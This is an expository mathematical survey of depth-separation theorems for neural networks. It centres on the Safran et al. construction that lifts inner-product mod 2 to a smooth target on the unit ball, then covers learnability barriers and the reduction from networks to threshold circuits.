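Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, allow any Lipschitz target but fix the distribution, which is uniform on the solid cube [−1, 1]^d. Let δ now be the square root of the average squared error. They show that every L-Lipschitz target has a depth-2 ReLU approximation of width

exp(O(min{(L²/δ²)·log(dδ²/L² + 2), d·log(L²/(dδ²) + 2)})).

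When L and δ are constant, the first expression is smaller for large d, and the width is again a power of d.

The proof writes the target as a sum of sines and cosines of π⟨K, x⟩, where each frequency K is a vector of d integers. Differentiating such a wave multiplies it by up to π‖K‖, so a function with large coefficients at high frequencies would be steep. If the target has matching values on opposite faces of the cube and coefficients α_K, the exact condition is

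π²·(sum of α_K²·‖K‖² over all K) ≤ L².

Removing every wave with ‖K‖ > k therefore adds at most L²/(π²k²) to the average squared error. For L = 1, keeping only the waves with ‖K‖ ≤ 2 leaves an average squared error of at most 1/(5π²), or about 0.02, because every removed wave has ‖K‖² ≥ 5. In 100 dimensions, about 64 million frequencies K satisfy ‖K‖ ≤ 2. The count grows only like d⁴ with the dimension d, because an integer vector of length at most 2 has at most four nonzero entries.

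Each wave depends on x only through ⟨K, x⟩, so a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons can build it. If the target does not match on opposite faces, Hsu and colleagues first extend it by reflection, which halves the lowest frequency. They draw the hidden weights at random, independently of the target, and fit only the output weights.

The cube in this theorem has radius √d. If we shrink it to fit the unit ball, a 1-Lipschitz target is even easier to approximate, because the best constant approximation has a squared error of at most 4/(π²d), or about 0.004 for d = 100.

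A function that is hard on the corners of a cube can be easy to approximate on uniform inputs from the whole cube, as IP shows. For bits, (−1)^IP is the product of the factors 1 − 2xᵢyᵢ, and the same formula defines a smooth function on the solid cube [0, 1]^(2d). For uniform inputs, the average of (1 − 2xᵢyᵢ)² is 1 − 1 + 4/9 = 4/9, so the mean square of the product is (4/9)^d. For d = 100 this is about 6 × 10⁻³⁶, which is also the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. The function still equals +1 or −1 at every corner, but uniform inputs are almost never near a corner.

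The theorem limits the average error only under the uniform distribution, so a target might still be hard to approximate under another distribution. Suppose the new distribution has density at most M times the uniform density on the cube. Any network's average squared error is then at most M times its error under the uniform distribution, so polynomial width still suffices for constant accuracy when M is constant. Width exponential in d can be necessary only if M grows at least in proportion to d.

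### Eldan and Shamir's Fourier method

Two lower-bound methods for depth-2 networks do not use circuits. One, due to Eldan and Shamir, uses the Fourier transform. They choose an input distribution with density φ², where φ is the Fourier transform of the indicator function of a ball of volume 1. The average squared error between a network N and a target f is then the squared L2 distance between Nφ and fφ. The Fourier transform preserves this distance, so it is enough to compare the transforms of Nφ and fφ.

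A neuron σ(⟨w, x⟩ + b) is constant in every direction perpendicular to w, so its Fourier transform lies on the line through the origin in the direction of w. Multiplying the neuron by φ thickens this line into a tube with the same radius R as the ball of volume 1, which is between √d/5 and √d/2. On a sphere of radius 2R, the tube covers only the points within 30° of the line. In high dimension, these make up less than a 2^(−d) fraction of the sphere, and the fraction is even smaller on larger spheres. The m tubes of a network with m neurons therefore cover almost none of the space beyond radius 2R unless m is exponential in d.

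If f is radial, the transform of fφ is radial too and spreads evenly over each sphere. The proof still needs a radial f for which a constant share of the transform's squared mass lies beyond radius 2R. Eldan and Shamir divide the region between two spheres, both with radii of order √d, into about d² thin shells. They set f to +1 or −1 on each shell, except for a few where φ is too close to zero and they set f to 0. Each shell contributes enough mass at high frequencies, but these contributions might cancel. Under random signs the cross terms average to zero, so some choice of signs keeps a constant share of the mass at high frequencies. A smoothed version of f has a Lipschitz constant of order d².

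This argument doesn't depend on the size of the weights, and the neurons can have different activation functions, because only their directions determine the tubes. But the tubes are thin only because the transform of φ vanishes outside a ball, which forces φ to extend over all of space. The resulting distribution has heavy tails. The probability that ‖x‖ > r falls only in proportion to 1/r, so the average distance from the origin is infinite. A lower bound with unlimited weights and bounded inputs needs a different construction.

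Venturi and colleagues apply the same method to a target that is not radial:

f(x) = e^(2πir(⟨v, x⟩ + ⟨w, x₊⟩)),

where x₊ replaces every negative coordinate of x by 0 and r now sets the frequency. Within each of the 2^d regions where the signs of the coordinates are fixed, f is a single wave, and its frequency vector differs from region to region. A few tubes cannot contain all of these frequencies. The squared error of a network with m neurons is at least 1 − m·α^d·poly(d) for some constant α < 1, whatever its weights. Always outputting 0 has error 1, so small networks gain almost nothing. The inputs have independent coordinates, but the distribution is still heavy-tailed, and r must grow at least like d².

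### Daniely's method on the sphere

The other method, from *Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017), is much shorter and closely resembles the correlation argument for IP. The input consists of two independent, uniformly random unit vectors x and x′ in d dimensions, and the target is a function f of their inner product ⟨x, x′⟩. Spherical harmonics, which play the role of waves on a sphere, split the target into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The part of degree n is a multiple of a fixed function hₙ(x, x′).

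Let N(d, n) be the number of linearly independent spherical harmonics of degree n. The function hₙ is an equally weighted sum of N(d, n) orthogonal products, each a function of x times a function of x′. A neuron depends only on ⟨v, x⟩ and ⟨v′, x′⟩ for two directions v and v′, and the part of it that can correlate with hₙ is a single product of the same form. The correlation is therefore at most 1/√N(d, n) times the neuron's norm. For IP, the 2^d orthogonal rows of the ±1 matrix gave the factor 2^(−d/2) in the same way.

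If f is far from every polynomial of degree below n, a good approximation has to reproduce the high-degree parts of f. The number of neurons this requires is about √N(d, n) divided by the largest norm of any neuron. The method therefore needs a bound on the weights, though the weight bound can be exponential in d.

The method also needs a high degree. For d = 100, there are only 5,049 harmonics of degree 2, but about 3 × 10²³⁸ of degree 10,000. Daniely uses the target sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩) with n = d² and shows that depth-2 ReLU networks with weights up to 2^d need width 2^(Ω(d log d)) to approximate it. For d = 100, the paper's formula gives more than 10⁵⁵ neurons. With two hidden layers, a width of 16πd⁵/δ is enough for an error of at most δ everywhere.

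This target oscillates extremely fast. The inner product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d, and for d = 100 the sine completes 100,000 periods between −0.1 and 0.1. A 1-Lipschitz function f barely changes over the same range, and the constant f(0) approximates it with mean squared error at most 1/d.

Daniely's target is also a radial function of x + x′. Since x and x′ have length 1, ‖x + x′‖² = 2 + 2⟨x, x′⟩, so the target is a sine of ‖x + x′‖², up to sign. Dividing sin(2πd³‖x‖²) by 2πd³ makes its Lipschitz constant at most 2 on the unit ball, but for d = 100 the result never exceeds 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ in absolute value.

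Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, extend the method to a more natural setting, with standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and the target sin(4π√d·‖x‖²). They replace spherical harmonics with Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under this distribution. Averaging a neuron over all rotations leaves only its radial part, which is exponentially small at degree d. If each neuron's contribution has norm at most M, a depth-2 network needs width of order 2^(d/4)/M to reach a small enough constant error. A depth-3 ReLU network of polynomial width is enough. The proof assistant Lean has checked the whole proof. However, the target is steep, with a slope that reaches 8πd (about 2,500 for d = 100) at the typical distance of √d from the origin.

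### The accuracies on a common scale

Rescaling makes these results comparable. In their 2024 paper, Safran and colleagues rescale earlier targets to have a fixed Lipschitz constant and place all or most of the input distribution in the unit ball. They ask how small the average squared error must be before the lower bound applies.

In Eldan and Shamir's construction, the Lipschitz constant is of order d² and the radius is of order √d, so their product is of order d^2.5. Dividing a constant squared error by the square of this product gives an error of order d⁻⁵. In Daniely's method, there are already exponentially many harmonics at degrees proportional to d, so a sine with a frequency of order d^1.5 is enough for an exponential bound, and the error is of order d⁻³. The error for the Gaussian target is also of order d⁻³, since the slope is of order d and the radius is about √d.

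Safran, Eldan and Shamir removed the oscillation by reducing the 2016 result to the simple function max{0, 1 − ‖x‖}, but the reduction loses another factor of d².

| Work | Inputs | Target | Squared error, up to constants | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | heavy-tailed, radial | radial, oscillating | d⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Daniely | two unit spheres | radial after a change of variables, oscillating | d⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
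| Safran, Eldan and Shamir | heavy-tailed, radial | radial, not oscillating | d⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Venturi and colleagues | heavy-tailed, independent coordinates | not radial, oscillating | d⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Bortolotto and colleagues | Gaussian | radial, oscillating | d⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |

None of these bounds applies to a squared error of 0.01 in high dimension. A sharper analysis could not change this for the radial targets on the unit ball, because a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate them to any constant error.

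### What a constant-accuracy target must look like

If a target is exponentially hard to approximate to constant accuracy, and the Lipschitz constant and radius are also constant, then the target cannot be radial. Any small depth-3 network that computes it must have weights that grow with d. The input distribution must also put much of its probability in regions where a uniform distribution would put almost none. The target does not need to oscillate quickly.

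IP on the corners of a cube already has most of these properties. It is not radial, and its inputs occupy exponentially many isolated points. The remaining problem is that neighbouring corners can have different answers but are only 0.14 apart after we shrink the cube for d = 100 to the unit ball. Safran and colleagues solve this by adding coordinates to each corner that keep all the corners a constant distance apart.

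## Building a hard smooth target on the unit ball

Safran and colleagues construct their target by moving IP to real inputs. They attach extra coordinates to each corner of the cube, and they replace each bit with a small interval so that the inputs have a density. The construction gave the first exponential separation of depth 3 from depth 2 in which the Lipschitz constant, the accuracy and the radius are all constant. It also answered a question that Safran and colleagues had posed in 2019.

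### Thickening the corners

An early version of the paper keeps the cube at its original size. It replaces each 0 bit with a uniformly random number between 0 and 1/4, and each 1 bit with one between 3/4 and 1. The input then lies in one of 2^(2d) smaller cubes at the corners of the unit cube, and the target is IP of the rounded coordinates. To extend the target to the whole unit cube, Safran and colleagues multiply it by the smallest of 4|xᵢ − 1/2|, 4|yᵢ − 1/2| and 1 over all i. The product falls to 0 wherever a coordinate equals 1/2 and has Lipschitz constant 4.

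The smaller cubes fill only a fraction 2^(−2d) of the unit cube, so the density on them is 2^(2d) times the uniform density. The theorem that every such function is easy for uniform inputs therefore does not apply here.

The unit cube does not fit into a ball of constant radius, so this version did not fully answer the 2019 question. The final construction divides the corner coordinates by 4√d. For d = 100, this puts neighbouring corners 0.025 apart. The thickened corners come within 1/(6√d), or about 0.017, of each other, and a function that rises from 0 to 1 across that gap has a slope of 60.

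### A label point for every corner

To separate the corners again, Safran and colleagues give each one its own label, a point z in another 2d dimensions. Every label has length 0.8, and any two labels are more than 0.4 apart. The corner (x, y) becomes the point

(z, x/(4√d), y/(4√d))

in 4d dimensions. Two neighbouring corners still have almost the same last 2d coordinates, but their labels keep them more than 0.4 apart.

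This requires 2^(2d) well-separated labels in only 2d dimensions. We can place them greedily on a sphere, each at least 30° from all earlier ones. The process stops only when the caps of angular radius 30° around the chosen points cover the whole sphere, so the number of points is at least the number of caps needed to cover it. For d = 100, the sphere lies in 200 dimensions and one cap covers about 2^(−204) of it, so the process places at least 15 times as many points as the 2^200 corners need. *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (Jenssen, Joos and Perkins, 2018) improves this covering bound by a factor that grows linearly with the dimension, but the older bound is enough here. On a sphere of radius 0.8, two points 30° apart are at distance 1.6·sin 15°, or about 0.414.

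### The support, the distribution and the target

Each of these 2^(2d) points is the lowest corner of a tiny cube of side 1/(12√d). The cube has all 4d dimensions, so both the label and the bits vary within it.

- The support is the union of the tiny cubes.
- The distribution is uniform on the support. Drawing from it amounts to choosing a corner (x, y) uniformly and then adding a uniformly random offset from the tiny cube.
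- The target f equals IP(x, y) throughout the tiny cube that belongs to (x, y).

Multiplying the last 2d coordinates by 3√d puts each of them in [0, 1/4] or [3/4, 1], as in the early version, and rounding then recovers the bits of x and y.

None of the relevant lengths depends on d.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a label | chosen | 0.8 |
| Length of the shrunken corner (x, y) | at most √(2d)/(4√d) | 0.354 |
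| Length of label and corner together | √(0.8² + 0.354²) | 0.875 |
| Diagonal of a tiny cube | √(4d)/(12√d) | 0.167 |
| Largest distance from the origin | 0.875 + 0.167 | 1.04 |
| Smallest gap between two tiny cubes | 0.4 − 0.167 | 0.233 |
| Lipschitz constant of f | 1/0.233 | 4.3 |

The November 2024 version of the paper gives the diagonal as 1/36, which is the square of the correct value, 1/6. With 1/36, the support would fit inside the unit ball, but with 1/6, the plain norm bound extends slightly beyond it. Dividing all coordinates by 1.05 brings the support inside the ball. This raises the Lipschitz constant to 4.5, and the same networks work with their first-layer weights multiplied by 1.05.

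The values of f outside the support do not affect the error. One smooth choice, before rescaling, is

f(p) = max{0, 1 − D(p)/0.233},

where D(p) is the distance from p to the nearest tiny cube on which IP is 1. A distance function has Lipschitz constant 1, so f has Lipschitz constant 4.3 everywhere. It equals 0 on the cubes where IP is 0, because these are at least 0.233 away.

### Why random labels do not help the network

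Some choices of labels would make IP easy to compute. Suppose we sort the label points by their first coordinate, then assign the lowest ones to the corners where IP is 0 and the rest to the corners where IP is 1. A single threshold neuron that reads this coordinate then computes IP. Safran and colleagues therefore match labels to corners at random, and they prove that almost none of these matchings help a small network with limited weights compute IP.

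The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Each of n inputs is given a sign, +1 or −1, by a fair coin toss, and each function in the class is scored by the average product of its outputs with these signs. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the highest score. For depth-2 networks of width w with weights up to C, it is at most a polynomial in w, C and d, divided by √n. When n is exponential in d, a small network therefore cannot fit random signs to any useful extent, so it cannot memorise an exponentially long random list.

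The proof compares a random matching with a situation in which the labels carry no information.

1. Draw the label and the corner independently, so that every label can occur with every corner. If we fix the label, its contribution to each neuron is a constant, which we can add to the bias. What remains is an ordinary network on 2d bits. So if every small network on bits has an error above some c + ε for IP, every small network has an error above c + ε here too.

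2. Take a sample of n = 2^(2d/3) such pairs. Because the Rademacher complexity is low, every small network has nearly the same average error on the sample as on all pairs, with high probability. None of them can do much better than c + ε on the sample.

3. There are 2^(2d) labels and as many corners, so a sample of this size almost never contains any of them twice. A sample without repetitions has the same distribution as a piece of a random one-to-one matching.

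4. Cut a random matching of all labels and corners into 2^(4d/3) blocks of n pairs. The error estimate depends on the permitted failure probability δ only through √(ln(1/δ)). We can therefore make δ small enough for the estimate to hold on all blocks at once, at the cost of a factor of order √d. A network's error on the whole matching is the average of its errors on the blocks, so for large d it exceeds c.

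The blocks are necessary because the standard theorem on Rademacher complexity assumes independent samples, and the pairs in a one-to-one matching are not independent.

For d = 300, consider ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons and weights up to 10. A block then contains 2^200 pairs, and the errors on the block and on all pairs differ by less than 10⁻¹⁴. For d = 100, the same estimate is far above 1, which is too large to be useful, because the outputs of such a network can be in the millions and the squared error magnifies them. The theorem concerns large d, where the exponential growth of n outweighs this effect. The argument, in the form that Safran and colleagues prove, covers widths no greater than 2^(d/20) and weights no greater than 2^(d/40).

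### The theorem

Suppose a depth-2 network approximates f on the support with average squared error at most 1/400. The proof converts this network into a threshold circuit for IP.

1. *Fix the offset.* The offset within the tiny cube is independent of the corner. If the error averaged over all offsets is at most 1/400, there must be one offset for which the error over the corners is at most 1/400. (Safran and colleagues use Markov's inequality here and obtain 1/399.) Adding this fixed offset to every input changes each bias by at most C√d/3 and leaves the target unchanged. The paper's early version compares this step to one in the work of Vardi and colleagues on benign functions.

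2. *Remove the labels.* By the matching argument, there is a network of similar size that approximates IP on uniformly random bits with an error of at most 1/398.

3. *Build the circuit.* The random self-reduction and the staircases of threshold gates turn this network into a depth-2 circuit for IP, which needs exponentially many gates by the bound of Hajnal and colleagues.

Since each step increases the size only polynomially, the original network must already have been exponentially wide. The full theorem says that, for large enough d, there are an input distribution on the unit ball in 4d dimensions and a target f with a constant Lipschitz constant such that:

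- any depth-2 network with weights up to C and average squared error at most 1/400 has width at least exp(Ω(d))/poly(C);
- for every ε > 0, a depth-3 network of width O(d²/ε) with weights of order d/ε² is within ε of f at every point of the support.

The lower bound applies to every activation function whose values and total variation grow at most polynomially, provided the Rademacher complexity of its depth-2 networks satisfies the bound above. The upper bound requires an activation that can efficiently approximate Lipschitz functions of one variable. ReLU, sigmoid and threshold units meet all these conditions.

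In earlier separations, the ratio √ε/(L·r) shrank as the dimension d grew, where ε is the error, L the Lipschitz constant and r the radius. Here the ratio is a constant of about 0.01, with ε = 1/400, L = 4.5 and r = 1.

### Labels in two halves

We can avoid the random matching by choosing 2^d points p(x) on a sphere in d dimensions, one for each string x, with every two points at least 30° apart. We label the corner (x, y) with the pair (p(x), p(y)), scaled to length 0.8. Different corners differ in x or y, so their labels differ in at least one half and are at least 0.8·√2·sin 15°, or about 0.29, apart. The tiny cubes are then at least 0.126 apart, and the Lipschitz constant is about 8.

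With these labels, every neuron's weighted sum is a number that depends on x plus a number that depends on y. The correlation bound for IP needs only this form, because it holds for every order of the rows and columns. Changing which point belongs to which string can change the order, but it cannot raise a gate's correlation with IP above the bound.

The squared-error version of the correlation argument therefore applies directly for each fixed offset, without the Rademacher step, the self-reduction or the staircases for individual neurons. In the unit ball in 4d dimensions, a ReLU neuron with weights and bias up to C outputs at most C(2√d + 1). A network with average squared error ε must then have width

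m ≥ (1 − 2√ε)·2^(d/2)/(2C²(2√d + 1)),

up to lower-order terms. This is exponential for every fixed ε below 1/4, and it gives useful numbers already at d = 100.

The two-part version also makes the distribution more explicit. Storing a random matching takes a table with 2^(2d) entries. An error-correcting code with an efficient encoder can supply the points p(x) instead, which requires some more coordinates but lets a computer draw inputs from the distribution quickly.

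### A depth-3 network that computes the target

The depth-3 network ignores the labels. Let xᵢ and yᵢ now stand for the actual coordinates of the input, before the small rescaling by 1.05. For each position, two ReLU neurons compute

Aᵢ = max{12√d·(xᵢ + yᵢ) − 5, 0} − max{12√d·(xᵢ + yᵢ) − 6, 0}.

The factor 12√d is 4 times the scaling 3√d that recovers the bits. If both bits are 1, the scaled coordinates are at least 3/4 each, so 12√d·(xᵢ + yᵢ) is at least 6 and the difference of the two ReLUs is exactly 1. If at most one bit is 1, the scaled coordinates add up to at most 5/4, so 12√d·(xᵢ + yᵢ) is at most 5 and both ReLUs output 0. So Aᵢ is exactly the AND of the two bits, wherever the input lies in its tiny cube.

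The factor 3√d must be inside the brackets. The unscaled coordinates are at most 1/(3√d), so without the factor 4xᵢ + 4yᵢ would never reach 5, every bracket would be zero, and multiplying by 3√d outside the brackets would change nothing.

The second hidden layer receives the sum s = A₁ + … + A_d, which counts the positions where both strings have a 1. It computes a triangular wave

t(s) = max{s, 0} − 2·max{s − 1, 0} + 2·max{s − 2, 0} − …,

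with the last term at s − (d − 1). The wave rises from 0 to 1 between s = 0 and s = 1, falls back to 0 at s = 2, and continues in this way, so it is 0 at even counts and 1 at odd ones. The sum s needs no layer of its own, because each second-layer neuron can take it as a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs.

Let d = 3, x = 101 and y = 111. The corner coordinates for a 1 lie between 0.144 and 0.192, and those for a 0 lie between 0 and 0.048. The table shows one possible input passing through the first layer, using 12√3 ≈ 20.8.

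| Position | Bits | Coordinates | 12√3·(xᵢ + yᵢ) | Outputs of the two ReLUs | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.15, 0.16 | 6.44 | 1.44 and 0.44 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.02, 0.19 | 4.36 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0.18, 0.15 | 6.86 | 1.86 and 0.86 | 1 |

The sum is 2, and the wave gives 2 − 2·1 + 2·0 = 0, which is IP(101, 111). If the last bit of y changes to 0, its coordinate might be 0.03. The value in the third row then drops to 4.36, so A₃ becomes 0, and the sum and the output are both 1.

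The network has 2d neurons in its first hidden layer and d in its second. For d = 100, that is 300 neurons, and no weight or bias exceeds 130, even after the rescaling. Under the same limit, the bound for two-part labels requires a depth-2 network to have about 1.4 × 10⁹ neurons for an error of 1/400, and 1.7 × 10⁸ for an error of 0.2.

For other activations, the first layer approximates each AND to within ε/(2d), and the second approximates the wave to within ε/2. The wave has slope at most 1, so the d errors in the count change the output by at most ε/2, and the total error is at most ε.

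The first-layer weights grow like √d, and by the result of Venturi and colleagues some growth is unavoidable.

### Large weights and ordinary data

Safran and colleagues consider the limit on the weights mild, because stable gradient descent would need exponentially many steps to produce weights large enough to escape the lower bound. This makes networks with huge weights less of a concern, but it does not prove that a small network with such weights fails to approximate the target. According to Safran, it is still open whether a bound for unlimited weights can hold with constant accuracy, a constant Lipschitz constant and a support of at most polynomial radius.

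The input distribution is also unlike ordinary data. For d = 100, it consists of 2^200 isolated clusters that together occupy around 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the ball's volume, and flipping one bit moves the input to a distant cluster with an unrelated label. The theorem proves that dimension alone can make a function hard for depth-2 networks to approximate under some distribution, but it gives no reason to expect the same difficulty with images or text.

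### Can training find the depth-3 network?

The small depth-3 network exists, but a training algorithm might not find it. In the early version of their paper, Safran and colleagues suggested that the network's simple structure might make it learnable by gradient descent and left the question for later work. Results on related problems suggest that gradient descent would not learn it.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, study fully connected networks whose inputs are n uniformly random bits. The networks start from random weights and learn by noisy gradient descent, with polynomial limits on the step size and the precision of the gradients. They prove that training can do noticeably better than always outputting 0 only if the target has a noticeable correlation with the parity of k bits or of n − k bits, where k stays bounded as n grows. IP, with values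 +1 and −1, has a correlation of exactly 2^(−d) in absolute value with every parity, so this training cannot do noticeably better than 0 on IP at any depth. For d = 100, the absolute correlation is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

The proof uses the fact that when the initial weights are independent and symmetric around zero, reordering the 2d inputs or negating some of them does not affect how well training works. If training could learn IP, it could therefore learn every function obtained from IP by these changes. No single function correlates noticeably with most of them, so a gradient carries very little information about which one is the target. Because a symmetric random start cannot have IP built in, Abbe and Boix-Adserà can prove hardness for one fixed function, while the statistical-query result of Malach and colleagues needed a whole family.

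Their theorem does not cover the distribution with label points, because the labels break the symmetry the proof relies on. It does show that a small depth-3 representation is not enough to make IP learnable on plain random bits.

Parity, which the second hidden layer has to compute, is difficult to learn even without the ANDs. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note that a depth-2 ReLU network with k + 1 neurons and moderate weights computes the parity of k bits exactly. They then analyze training such networks by gradient descent with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian starting point. Unless the width, the noise or the number of steps is exponential in k, the network's correlation with the parity, their measure of success, stays below e^(−k/18) with high probability. For the parity of 2,000 bits, a network with 1,000 neurons and noise of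 standard deviation 1 has a correlation below 10⁻⁴⁸ after 100,000 steps.

Training fails because it starts where the gradient is almost zero. A hidden neuron's gradient depends on how well a threshold gate with that neuron's weights correlates with the parity. For the plain majority gate, this correlation can be as large as about 1/√k, but for a gate with random Gaussian weights and no bias, Shoshani and Shamir prove that the mean square of the correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). The weights therefore move mostly because of the noise, with little influence from the data.

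Even if a network's first hidden layer computed all the ANDs, the network would still have to learn a parity of their outputs. These bits are 1 only a quarter of the time, whereas the theorem of Shoshani and Shamir assumes balanced bits. All such hardness results depend on the learning algorithm. Gaussian elimination recovers an unknown parity from about as many examples as there are bits, and both papers note that gradient descent can imitate such methods if the architecture and initial weights are designed for it.

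## Checking whether a planned theorem would settle an open circuit problem

The separation of depth 3 from depth 2 on the unit ball suggests further theorems, such as a separation of depth 5 from depth 4. Some of these would imply lower bounds for threshold circuits that researchers have failed to prove for decades. Such theorems may still be true, but proving one would also solve the circuit problem, so it is worth checking for this implication before attempting a proof.

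The main test comes from *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020), which shows how to convert a ReLU network with arbitrary weights into a threshold circuit that works on rounded inputs, and how to convert a circuit back into a network. Both conversions increase the depth by only a constant number of layers or a constant factor, so a separation between networks of two constant depths carries over to circuits.

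### What the reduction assumes

Vardi and Shamir say that depth-k networks approximate a target f if, for every polynomial q, some depth-k network of polynomial width has average squared error at most 1/q(d). A separation is then a target that networks of some constant depth k′ can approximate but networks of a smaller depth k cannot. The second condition holds if depth-k networks cannot approximate the target to within 1/400, so the barrier covers the usual constant-error separations.

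For continuous inputs, the reduction needs three conditions.

- *Almost-bounded support.* For every inverse polynomial δ, there is a polynomial R such that the input lies outside the box [−R, R]^d with probability at most δ. In other words, nearly all the probability lies within polynomial distance of the origin.
- *Almost-bounded conditional density.* For every inverse polynomial δ, there is a polynomial M such that the following holds for each coordinate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the other coordinates, the density of this coordinate given the others never exceeds M.
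- *Approximately bounded target.* For every inverse polynomial ε, there is a polynomial B such that clipping f to the interval [−B, B] changes it by at most ε in average squared error.

The uniform distribution on the unit ball shows why the second condition allows exceptions. If the other coordinates have squared length 1 − 2^(−d), the last one lies in an interval of length 2·2^(−d/2) and has density 2^(d/2−1) there. For d = 100 this density is about 6 × 10¹⁴, but such inputs are extremely rare. Vardi and Shamir verify the condition for this distribution, for Gaussians whose variance is at least an inverse polynomial in every direction, and for Daniely's inputs after the change of variables that makes his target radial.

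The third condition excludes targets such as 2^d·x₁, which a network can compute with a single exponentially large weight but a constant-depth network with small weights cannot approximate. The theorem places no limit on the Lipschitz constant of f. A second version covers discrete inputs on a grid with polynomial range and inverse polynomial spacing, and it does not require a density condition.

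### From a network to a threshold circuit

Let N be a ReLU network of constant depth k and polynomial width that approximates f, with no limit on its weights.

1. *Clip the output.* The expression max{N + B, 0} − max{N − B, 0} − B equals N clipped to [−B, B]. If f stays in this interval, clipping can only bring the output closer to f.

2. *Round the inputs.* Each coordinate moves to the nearest multiple of 1/p, for a large polynomial p. This step looks dangerous because a network with huge weights can be extremely steep. But if we vary one coordinate and fix the rest, the clipped network becomes a function of one variable with polynomially many linear pieces. A piece with slope above γ can have length at most 2B/γ, since its values stay in [−B, B]. The steep pieces are therefore short, and the density condition makes it unlikely that the input falls on or next to one.

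3. *Shorten the weights.* Vardi and Shamir copy hidden neurons until each one feeds a single neuron in the next layer. They then move the size of each later weight back through the ReLU, using identities such as 5·max{z, 0} = max{5z, 0}. All weights after the first layer become +1 or −1. For every grid point, they write down linear inequalities that fix which neurons are active and confine the output to a tiny interval. The original weights and biases solve this system. A lemma of Maass then gives a solution in fractions with polynomially many digits, even though there are exponentially many inequalities.

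4. *Compute in binary.* A threshold circuit can now do the network's arithmetic. It needs three layers to multiply the inputs by the first-layer weights and add the products, and one more for the ReLU. Each later layer of the network takes three, because multiplying by +1 or −1 costs nothing if the circuit keeps both a number and its negative. The circuit has depth 4 + 3(k − 1) = 3k + 1, polynomial size and polynomial weights.

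As a numerical example of step 2, suppose that d = 100, B = 1, M = 10, the grid spacing is 10⁻¹², and the network has 1,000 linear pieces along each coordinate. A piece is steep if its slope exceeds γ = 10⁸. Each coordinate lands on or next to a steep piece with probability at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Otherwise, rounding it changes the output by at most 10⁻⁴. Rounding all 100 coordinates therefore changes the output by at most 0.01, except with probability at most about 0.02. A finer grid combined with a higher cut-off for steepness makes both bounds smaller.

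The ReLU in step 4 takes a single layer because numbers are stored in two's complement, where the leading bit is 1 exactly when the number is negative. In four bits, for example, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101. For each of the other bits, the circuit subtracts the leading bit and outputs 1 if the result is positive. This leaves 0101 unchanged and turns 1101 into 0000.

### From a circuit back to a network

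For an integer z, the difference max{z, 0} − max{z − 1, 0} is 1 if z ≥ 1 and 0 if z ≤ 0. Two ReLU neurons can therefore replace a threshold gate with integer weights, and a circuit of depth m becomes a network with m hidden layers.

One extra hidden layer at the front converts the real inputs to bits. A ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1, so this layer uses steep ramps and can produce wrong bits when an input is very close to a rounding boundary. The density condition makes such inputs rare, and the final output stays between −B and 5B even on them, so they add little to the average error. The network's output sum converts the circuit's output bits back into a real number.

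A circuit of depth m thus gives a network of depth m + 2. With m = 3k + 1, any target that depth-k networks can approximate can also be approximated by networks of depth 3k + 3 with polynomial weights. For k = 2 this depth is 9, so huge weights in a depth-2 network save at most seven layers. For threshold circuits, replacing huge weights with polynomial ones adds only one layer.

### Counting the layers

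Suppose that depth-k′ networks approximate f and depth-k networks do not. The conversion turns a depth-k′ network that approximates f into a threshold circuit of depth 3k′ + 1. Let g be the function on bits that this circuit computes.

If a polynomial-size circuit of depth k − 2 computed g, we could add the input and output conversions to get a depth-k network that approximates f. No such network exists, so polynomial-size circuits for g need depth greater than k − 2, while depth 3k′ + 1 is enough. For example, separating network depth 5 from depth 4 would give a function with polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 16 but none of depth 2.

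| Depth k of the networks ruled out | Depth of the circuits ruled out | Status of the circuit problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | nothing to prove |
| 3 | 1 | solved: one gate cannot compute exclusive or |
| 4 | 2, with unlimited weights | open: this is the THR∘THR problem |
| 5 | 3 | open |
| 6 or more | 4 or more | open, and natural proofs cannot solve it if certain ciphers are secure |

If the network's weights are polynomially bounded, the row for k = 4 changes, because the circuits then have polynomial weights too, and Hajnal and colleagues have already separated depth 2 from depth 3 for such circuits. The open problems then start at k = 5.

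For k = 3 the reduction gives no new circuit bound. Safran therefore suggests that a natural next step is to separate depth 4 from depth 3 under the regularity assumptions. Vardi and Shamir show, however, that a radial target with a radial distribution cannot give this separation, because depth 3 suffices whenever some constant depth does.

The proof takes a network with small weights that approximates the function well and restricts it to a line through the origin on which its error is small. The restriction is a Lipschitz function of ‖x‖, which a depth-3 network can approximate. For sums of functions of single coordinates, even depth 2 suffices if any constant depth does, provided the coordinates are independent.

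### The natural-proofs barrier

For circuits of depth 4 and above, familiar methods fail for a general reason. Razborov and Rudich observed in 1997 that proofs of circuit lower bounds usually rely on a property of Boolean functions that meets three conditions.

- It is useful: no function with small circuits of the given type has the property.
- It is large: a noticeable fraction of all Boolean functions have it.
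- It is constructive: given the table of all 2^n values of a function, an algorithm can check the property in time polynomial in 2^n.

They called such proofs natural. According to *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017), most known circuit lower bounds are natural, some after a small modification.

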